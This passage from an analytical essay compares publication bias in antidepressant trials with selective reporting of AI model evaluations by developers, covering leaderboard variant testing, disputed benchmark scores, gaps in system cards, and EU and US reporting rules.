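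Eyding and colleagues calculated that the published data overstated the benefit over placebo by 99 to 115 percent. That figure compares odds ratios, so it can't be set beside the 32 percent for the 12 approved drugs. A standard approximation converts an odds ratio to an effect size:

$$g \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln(\text{odds ratio})$$

For remission, the result is about 0.51 in the published data and 0.09 in all the data. The published figure comes from a single trial of 254 patients, which Eyding and colleagues rated at high risk of bias because it was unclear how the investigators had randomised and blinded it.

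The conclusion that reboxetine is "ineffective" goes a little too far, and "no benefit proven" would be a better description. The confidence interval for remission extends to an odds ratio of 1.51, or an effect size of about 0.23, which is close to the FDA-based average for the four newer antidepressants. Reboxetine also did well in two small trials of hospital patients, who may be an exception. Still, the trials could detect a drug that worked. In the four that included both an SSRI and placebo, the SSRIs beat placebo and reboxetine did not.

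Five of the eight placebo-controlled trials of reboxetine finished between 1998 and 2000, after the drug went on sale in Europe. In those five trials combined, 42 percent of patients on reboxetine and 41 percent on placebo reached remission. Even a complete copy of what European regulators had in 1997 would have contained none of these results. Four of the five trials took place in North America, so the FDA may have seen evidence that the Europeans had not. Eyding and colleagues could not tell whether this explains the different decisions, because neither side had published its full assessment.

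The evidence on reboxetine suggests that the matching studies underestimate bias in antidepressant research as a whole, because they leave out the drugs with the weakest results. One drug is not enough to estimate by how much, and reboxetine may be an extreme case. IQWiG also obtained missing reports on mirtazapine for the same assessment, but these did not change IQWiG's conclusion about that drug. The published evidence on reboxetine was not uniformly favourable either. A 2009 network meta-analysis by Cipriani and colleagues had ranked it last of 12 antidepressants without using the manufacturer's unpublished trials.

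### Missing numbers

The FDA's files on approved drugs also have gaps. Kirsch and colleagues requested data on six antidepressants, covering 47 trials. For nine of the trials, the files did not give patients' average improvement, and all nine had failed to show a significant benefit. GlaxoSmithKline's website had the results of four. The team could not find results for the other five, four sertraline trials with 486 patients and one citalopram trial with 274. These five trials included 38 percent of the patients in the sertraline trials and 23 percent in the citalopram trials. Averaging only the remaining trials would have made both drugs look better than they were, so the team excluded both drugs.

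*Reporting bias in medical research* describes this as the FDA failing to disclose data. Kirsch and colleagues' own account, which Eyding and colleagues quote, makes the narrower claim that the FDA disclosed that the trials had failed but not their average scores. Researchers who only need to know whether a trial succeeded can still count these trials.

Effect sizes are more vulnerable to gaps in the FDA's records. When a review describes a result only as "not significant", researchers may fill in a number that is too high or too low. If they leave the trial out, as Ahn-Horst and Turner had to with one unsuccessful trial of alprazolam, the FDA-based average will usually be too high, which makes the gap between it and the journals' average too small.

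Companies may also keep information from regulators, and comparing FDA files with the published literature cannot detect what is missing from both. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the example of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck tested against Alzheimer's disease. In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis of two trials showed a significant increase in deaths. The company did not promptly publish this finding or report it to the FDA.

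European files are not an easy substitute. Erhel, Scanff and Naudet (2020), in *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency*, examined the agency's public reports on psychiatric drugs. For 89 of the 137 trials, the reports lacked the numbers needed to calculate an effect size. They requested the full study reports for those 89 trials and had received 19 a year later. However, the agency does publish assessments of some drugs it rejects, and two of the applications they found had been refused.

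### Rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The agency long treated these letters as confidential, so the public usually had only the company's account of a rejection.

In 2015 Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or 14 percent, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The FDA said in July 2025 that companies also left out 85 percent of the concerns about safety and efficacy, so the omissions can't all have been minor manufacturing problems. When the agency had asked for a new trial, about 40 percent of companies did not say so. These figures suggest that a company's announcement is a poor guide to why a drug failed, but they don't measure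 publication bias, because a press release is much shorter than a journal article and is written mainly for investors.

An FDA task force proposed releasing the letters in 2010, but the agency did not act on the idea. Scott Gottlieb, who later served as commissioner, blamed the staff time needed to remove confidential material.

On 10 July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 letters, all about drugs it had since approved. Most were already public, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*. The 89 letters it released that September were a bigger change. They concerned pending or withdrawn applications, and Wicks and Butler (2025) note in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never had access to such letters before.

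The releases stopped in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. According to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*, the agency had until then decided for itself what to remove from each letter, and the petition asked it to give companies notice and a chance to respond. When the FDA resumed in July, it posted 14 letters, only three of which raised clinical issues. PharmaVoice reported that some were so heavily redacted that whole sections were unreadable. In October, the FDA promised in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) to be as forthcoming as possible about the reasons for its decisions. About six weeks later, the releases appeared to have stopped again.

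The agency also planned to propose a rule that October to "clarify and expand the discretion" of its commissioner to publish the letters, according to RAPS. A formal rule might make the policy harder to interrupt.

Researchers could not repeat the antidepressant comparison for rejected drugs even with a steady supply of letters, because a letter explains what the FDA found wrong with an application but does not replace the full review's list of trials, primary outcomes and results. The letters released in 2025 went back only to 2020, long after the FDA had rejected reboxetine.

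### Two positive trials

According to Erhel and colleagues, FDA guidance sets two positive studies as the criterion for showing that a drug works. It doesn't limit how many trials a company may run to get them. Vilazodone, for example, reached the market with two successful trials and five unsuccessful ones.

Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that each trial has a 2.5 percent chance of a significant result in its favour. The chance of at least two such results in $k$ trials is

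$$1 - 0.975^{k} - k \times 0.025 \times 0.975^{k-1}$$

If each trial of an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of favoring the drug by luck, the chance of at least two such successes is about 1 in 1,600 with two trials, 1 in 170 with five, and 1 in 41 with ten. Two successes are therefore much stronger evidence if a company ran only two trials than if it ran ten, and a doctor who sees only the two successful articles can't tell how many trials the company ran.

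This weakness in the approval standard does little harm to the matching studies, because they use the result of every trial, not the approval decision. But it does affect which drugs they include. Some weak drugs are approved partly because of lucky results in two trials, while equally good drugs with worse luck are left out. The FDA-based averages are therefore probably a little higher than the drugs' true effects. The FDA had already judged the trials in these studies, so a later change in the number of trials it requires would not alter the findings.

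The FDA's verdict on each trial is a bigger concern because it depends on whether the primary outcome reached statistical significance. Under a strict rule, a fairly successful trial can count as a failure, as happened with the alprazolam trial in which the drug beat placebo on five of seven primary outcomes. An article calling that trial a success would have been defensible. Where the FDA's verdicts are too harsh, studies that compare articles against them will count too many articles as misleading.

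The FDA's statistical methods could also make the journals' exaggeration look larger than it was. Its reviews of the older antidepressants generally used last observation carried forward, which in Goldstein and colleagues' trial gave duloxetine a smaller advantage than the mixed model did. If the mixed model was closer to the truth, an article that used it would have corrected the FDA's figure, but the comparison would count the correction as inflation. This could explain only part of the gap between the FDA's files and the journals, because the 23 trials without an article account for more than half of it.

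### Flaws in the trials themselves

FDA staff can reanalyse a company's data but can't run a better trial, so any weakness in the design will affect both the FDA review and the journal article.

A company can make its drug look better by comparing it with a weak dose of a competitor's. In five of the reboxetine trials, the SSRI dose may have been too low for a fair comparison. In the trials against fluoxetine, patients on fluoxetine took 25 to 50 percent of its maximum approved dose, while those on reboxetine took 67 to 83 percent of its maximum. Eyding and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because higher doses of fluoxetine have not clearly worked better and reboxetine did worse than the SSRIs anyway. With a more effective drug, the same design could produce a misleading success, which the FDA's files and the published paper would both report accurately.

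Side effects can also undermine blinding. In the placebo-controlled reboxetine trials, 84 percent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 72 percent on placebo. Some patients may have guessed which pill they were taking, and those who thought they were on the drug may have expected to improve and so rated themselves as more improved.

Other important comparisons may be missing altogether. Erhel and colleagues looked at 26 European approvals for which a comparison with an existing drug would have been relevant. In 21 of them, no trial showed that the new drug was better. In nine of those 21, the companies included an older drug in the trials, but only to check that the trial could detect an effective treatment, and the agency's report did not compare the two drugs. A regulator's file can therefore contain all the evidence on whether a drug beats placebo but little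 that helps a doctor choose between drugs.

A flaw that affects both records equally does not change the difference between them. Let $g$ be a drug's true effect size, $b$ the error that the trial design adds to both records, and $r$ the extra exaggeration in the journals. Then

$$\underbrace{(g+b+r)}_{\text{journals}} - \underbrace{(g+b)}_{\text{FDA}} = r$$

For the 12 older antidepressants, the average effect size is 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records. Flaws that inflate both averages equally, such as poor blinding, don't change the difference of about 0.10, but they do change how large it is relative to the drugs' real benefit. If such flaws had added 0.10 to both averages, the true effect size would be 0.21. The difference would then be 48 percent of the real benefit instead of 32 percent, and the published figure would be nearly twice the true one.

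## Evidence of selective reporting in AI developers' evaluations

Companies that develop AI models also run their own evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which put the same set of questions to different models. When a developer releases a model, it usually reports some of the results in a document called a system card or model card. It can run as many evaluations as it likes before the release, and it mostly chooses which ones to report.

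No published study appears to have compared a developer's complete list of evaluations with the results it published, as Turner and colleagues did for 74 antidepressant trials. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper introducing a daily test of language models, cites work that describes developers as often selective about which results they publish, but the rate is unknown and can't be calculated without a complete list. Researchers have instead traced some unpublished attempts, rerun some of the developers' tests and checked system cards for gaps.

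### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best evidence of unpublished attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns millions of these "battles" into a score $R$ for each model, using a formula that links scores to the chance of winning:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

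A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53 percent of its battles against the other model, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from Chatbot Arena on 2 million battles, or head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models that developers were testing anonymously. They traced 27 to Meta, which was testing them shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer could see how its variants had scored, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

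Singh and colleagues did not have the private variants' final scores, so they could not tell whether Meta had released its highest scorer or how much it had gained. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said they had begun the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It denied that the policy was secret, since it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four from Cohere, all part of their own experiments,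 but they left out image models and covered a shorter period.

Both sides accept that developers tested several variants privately and that the site published scores only for models the public could use, but they disagree about whether this was fair. LMArena defends the practice as a way to help developers find their best model.

That defence has some force, because 27 variants of a model are more like 27 candidate drugs than 27 trials of one drug. A drug company that abandons a weak candidate hides nothing about the drug it eventually sells. But if the variants are nearly identical, a low score for one is evidence about the others, and publishing only the highest score makes the released model look better than it is.

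### The best of 27

The size of this bias is easiest to calculate when the variants are equally good. The highest score will usually be too high, as it is when an author picks the best of several trial outcomes. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ variants will exceed their true score by an average of $m_n$ standard deviations, where

$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

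Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. The formula is a special case of one in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*. For 27 variants it gives about 2.0, so the best of them should score about two standard deviations above their average by luck alone.

To convert this into Arena points, one needs the standard deviation of a single score. For a model with $v$ votes, all from battles against evenly matched opponents, it is roughly

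$$s \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{v}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{v}}$$

which gives 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 points for 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected luck of the best (standard deviations) | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

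These figures are close to LMArena's estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They are far below the gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants that Singh and colleagues mention in a summary of their simulation. Elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with 100 points from ten. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and the objection seems right. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, much more than luck would produce.

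Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on LMArena itself, submitting the same Cohere model twice without telling the operator. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can keep the higher score benefits from the noise. Two copies of one model typically differ by about 12 points when each has 1,000 votes.

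In a second experiment they submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in voters' preferences as well as luck. Choosing the higher-scoring version here is ordinary product development, although a version that Arena's visitors prefer is not necessarily better at anything else.

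LMArena's strongest point is that the effect of luck on a model's score shrinks after release, because the site keeps collecting votes and the new ones aren't selected to favour the model. If the winning score rests on 3,000 votes and visitors add another 3,000, about half of the original luck remains in the combined score. A drug trial, by contrast, is over when the company decides whether to publish it. The luck may still fade too late for competing AI developers, since a new model gets much of its publicity in its first few days.

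After the dispute, LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes arrived. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), apply a similar label to any model that a developer tested anonymously before release. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. They cannot stop the test of a model that is already public, and the site will publish that model's score whatever it is.

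In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard that differed from the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version. The original score may have been accurate for the customised model, but readers could easily have taken it for the downloadable model's score, and new votes could not correct that mistake. Arena now requires developers who offer a model on the site before its official release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

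### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

Outsiders can also check a published result by rerunning the test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and that no other available model had reached 2 percent. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested o3 when it went on sale the following April and got a score of around 10 percent, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

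A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, because 15 percentage points would be nearly three standard errors even with only 100 problems. A difference in computing power is a fairly innocent explanation. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means letting the model use a great deal of computing power on each problem. The version on sale used less. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score as a lower bound, so a careful reader could have seen that 25 percent was the top of a range.

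The announcement was therefore misleading mainly in its emphasis. Customers wanted to know how well the product they could buy would perform, but the headline figure came from a more expensive way of running it. The drug articles that led with a favourable analysis and put a less favourable one further down were misleading in a similar way.

Epoch AI was not entirely independent either. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and owns its content, as Crouse points out in *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many contributors to the benchmark did not know about that involvement. Epoch AI nevertheless published a score well below the one OpenAI reported.

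A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, or at least one no higher than the previous model's. OpenAI's system card for o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59 percent, so o3 seemed no better at virology. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared this with results from SecureBio, which designed the test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list, while SecureBio asked them to identify every correct answer, which is much harder. On SecureBio's version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent.

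Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been close to its ceiling, where it could no longer separate good models from better ones. The case is poor evidence that OpenAI chose the format because of the result it gave, since OpenAI had named the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the system card came out. As with the two ways of handling dropouts in drug trials, both sets of scores can be accurate and still lead readers to different conclusions.

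Outside checks like these are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 groups where more than one organisation had reported on the same measure (52 percent), the scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold.

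The threshold makes no allowance for chance, and the organisations may have run the models with different settings. Outsiders also choose which scores to check, and may be more likely to check suspicious ones. For these reasons, the comparison does not show that half of all developers' scores are wrong. In the drug studies, Turner and colleagues could compare an article with the FDA's analysis of the same patients. Rerunning an AI benchmark is a new experiment, so a difference in scores is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer ran the original.

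Developers seldom report the basic settings needed to repeat their tests. Reuel and colleagues checked for these settings, such as the maximum length of the model's answer, in 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The developers' records contained none of them, and the outsiders' contained about 17 percent. Some developers may have documented settings in places that the database did not capture.

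### What system cards leave out

Reed and colleagues compared the chemical and biological risk sections of three detailed system cards with STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to interpret tests of these risks. The cards, from the spring of 2025, were for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least two of the researchers judged most of the evaluations independently, and the team sent its assessments to the companies for comment before finishing.

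Between them, the cards partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single card came close to that number. On any one test, Gemini's card met at most five of the 19 criteria that applied, and Claude's met at most 11 of 23. Each company included something that another left out. For example, Google gave margins of error for the virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts.

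Google made its results much harder to interpret by omitting human scores. Its model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts on the six tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the others. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison is unfair to them. The articles on iloperidone similarly left out its poor results against an established drug.

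None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. For example, none specified concrete results that would have proved the company's conclusions about its model wrong. A drug trial's protocol does this by naming a primary outcome. Without an equivalent, a company that runs a dozen tests of biological knowledge can decide which ones matter after seeing the scores. Reuel and colleagues likewise found no link to a preregistered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection.

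These were also some of the best system cards available. Reed and colleagues chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough to assess. Some other developers had published no card for their main model, or one with too little detail to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers of all sizes share models. More than 90 percent covered evaluation metrics, but only about 65 percent covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

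A checklist can identify tests that a card describes badly, but not tests it never mentions. Changes in reporting over time provide some evidence of these omissions. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 release reports from 0 (not covered) to 3 (covered in detail) on each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Meta reported thoroughly on bias for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and the researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though the two groups had different mixes of developers and the first included only four models.

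Meta had already reported on bias, so a lack of methods is unlikely to explain why it later stopped. The team also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit groups that develop models. One said companies did not want to look bad over their environmental impact, "so they just don't report anything". Another called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and said that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped to sell the product, affected business metrics or were required by regulation.

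The interviews are the most direct evidence of motive so far, but they come from a small number of anonymous people. They also describe two different problems, since some companies measure bias and withhold bad results, as drug companies did with failed trials, while others never measure it. Both problems leave the same gap in a system card, and only a company's internal records could show which one caused it.

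In the study, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. But many of the outside evaluations came from searches for papers on each subject, and a paper about bias will cover bias in detail. A developer's report has to cover every subject and scores 0 for each one it skips. The gap therefore exaggerates how much more thorough the outside evaluations are, though these differences probably don't explain all of it.

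### Less flattering results that developers published

Developers sometimes publish unflattering results. BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI's December results for o3 included the lower FrontierMath score as well as the headline one. In the study of release reports by Reuel and colleagues, Meta was unusually open about its environmental impact, averaging 2.75 out of 3 for detail, even though an interviewee said companies feared looking bad on this subject.

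These examples count against the idea that developers publish only flattering results, but they provide little information about how often developers withhold unflattering ones. Journals also published a few honest reports of failed antidepressant trials, but the literature was still badly misleading.

Outsiders could also check OpenAI's FrontierMath score once o3 was on sale, as Epoch AI did. But they can't see a disappointing score on an internal benchmark unless the company publishes it.

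It isn't always clear which results are unfavourable to an AI developer. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to beat placebo. An AI developer that reports a dangerous ability may alarm regulators, but it also advertises a powerful model. Publishing such a result may harm the developer less than publishing a failed trial would harm a drug company, so disclosing dangerous abilities in system cards is not strong evidence that a developer also discloses weak performance.

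### Control over outside evaluators' reports

Outside evaluations are a useful check only if the evaluators can publish what they find. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies were meanwhile seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take trade secrets to competitors.

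The fear is reasonable, but another person told Reuters that the information a company considers secret can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risks. The companies also choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator that hopes for more work has some reason to accept cuts, even if its contract lets it refuse.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may state when it has made large cuts. A reader who sees such a statement at least knows that something is missing, which readers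 of the pooled drug trials often did not know.

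## What an auditor would need to make the same comparison for AI

An evaluator can report only on its own tests, even if it is free to publish everything it finds. To learn what a developer left out of a system card, an auditor needs a record of the tests the developer ran. The FDA's files provided that record for drugs. New rules in Europe and the United States have produced parts of such a record for AI models, but outsiders can see very little of it.

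### From trial files to test logs

Turner and colleagues could match trials to articles because the FDA had a list of the trials before anyone knew the results. To make the same comparison for AI, an auditor would need developers to register their planned evaluations with an outside party before running them. No developer appears to do this. Developers probably have most of the information already, since the software that runs an evaluation can log every run, but an auditor could not rely on a log that the developer can edit.

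The FDA also had each trial's primary outcome on file. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is one score, calculated in a stated way, with a rule for what the developer will conclude from it. Suppose a model gets eight attempts at each task in a coding benchmark and has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on any one attempt. It will score about 30 percent if only the first attempt counts, but $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94 percent, if one success in eight is enough. Both measures are legitimate, so readers need to know that the developer chose one before seeing the scores. Developers seldom make such a commitment, and none of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues examined contained one.

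FDA reviewers could reanalyse each patient's data. In an AI evaluation, the raw data are the transcripts, which record what the model received, what it produced and how the grader scored it. Outsiders have one advantage over drug researchers in that they can rerun a public benchmark on a model that is on sale, though they can't rerun a private test. The system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that the card gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test required planning or just recalling facts.

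Matching also requires names that are consistent across documents, which AI results often lack. While building the database for *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Benchmark names have the same problem. A GPT-5 score listed under "MATH" could be traced to one part of MATH-500, a shorter version of the benchmark. The team wrote software to reconcile the names, so the inconsistencies make matching harder but don't prevent it.

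The public could eventually read the FDA's reviews, but nobody outside government has a comparable right to read the evaluation records that AI developers now file.

### The European filing

The closest AI equivalent of an FDA application is the Model Report, which developers of the most advanced models send to the EU's AI Office. The office is part of the European Commission and has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

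The Model Report comes from a voluntary code of practice that offers companies one way to comply with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only its safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta did not sign.

That chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires signatories to report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" of a model. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The report must also explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. The developer must give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires.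 If the office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later.

This is much more than any system card has to contain, but it falls short of the FDA's list in two ways. Drug companies must report every investigation they sponsored of a drug, while the code covers only "relevant" results. Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the code lets developers decide what is relevant. The report also arrives after the developer has seen the results. The code requires developers to write down beforehand how much risk they will accept, but they can finish that document as late as two weeks before release, when they may already have many of the test results.

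The raw data are limited too, since developers need to include only five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a grading fault affected 10 percent of the answers, five samples would miss it 59 percent of the time, while fifty would miss it about 0.5 percent of the time. The office can ask for more samples, and developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years in case the office requests them.

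The public gets a summary at most. Developers have to publish one only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

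### American laws and government testers

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, instead requires developers to publish their reports themselves. They must do so by the time they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe the role of any outside evaluators. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says they can include this information in a system card. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

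The law therefore requires system cards for some purposes but gives an auditor nothing to compare them with. Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. GovBuddy's *SB 53* describes these summaries as confidential, and the state's public records law does not apply to them, so an auditor could not request them the way researchers requested the older FDA reviews.

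New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that its transparency reports are identical to California's, so the act will add little for an auditor at first. An earlier version would have given the state's attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That office can write rules and could conceivably use them to ask for more detail.

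Congress might override these laws. A House draft from June 2026 would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

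Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States get access to some models through agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. This access is voluntary. Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Martino Lena, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. An institute's tests help check a developer's claims, but they don't show which tests the developer ran but didn't report.

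| Arrangement | What the developer provides | When | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with methods and samples | By market release, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office | A summary, in some cases |
| California SB 53 | Summary and results of catastrophic-risk assessments | By release | The public | The report, with redactions |
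| California SB 53, internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Periodically | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Same report as in California | By release, from January 2027 | The public and a new state office | The report, with redactions |
| UK and US institutes | Access to some models | Often before release | The institute | Whatever the institute or developer publishes |

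All of these laws concern severe risks. If a developer tested 27 variants on a public leaderboard and promoted the best one, none of the laws would require it to report the other 26 scores unless they were relevant to those risks.

The AI Office could already make a partial comparison by checking each Model Report against the developer's public system card. It could protect commercial secrets by identifying developers only by number, as the Swedish agency did with drugs. The comparison would reveal results that companies had filed but not published, though not results they had also withheld from the office.

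### Registering an evaluation before running it

The most developed reporting standard is STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) with advice from 23 experts, some from AI companies. To satisfy one of its criteria in full, a developer must say what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

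In one hypothetical example, a developer sends its rule to the British and American institutes before testing. Under the rule, the developer will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five things happen, such as the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. The developer may change its interpretation later if something unforeseen turns up, but it has to say so.

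STREAM covers how well a developer reports the evaluations it chooses to include. A developer could score full marks on all of them and still leave out the most worrying test. An auditor would therefore need a register of evaluations as well as the STREAM checklist.

A useful entry in the register would specify the test, the exact version of the model, the score that counts and the rule for interpreting it. It would also have to describe how hard the testers will try to get good answers, because extra attempts, better prompts and software tools can raise a model's score a great deal. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated testing from Singapore's AI safety institute, tells evaluators to design a protocol and experiment with ways of drawing out a model's abilities before the main run. Those experiments also produce scores, so unless the register records how many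 were run, a developer could try twenty set-ups and then register the one that worked best as its plan.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that advance registration is practical. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026, including the rules for which future models would qualify. Six models qualified after that date, and the researchers ran the protocol on all of them, using the first as the main test. They could not have seen the results before registering because the models had not yet been released. A developer can't promise this about its own model, because it can test the model at any time during training.

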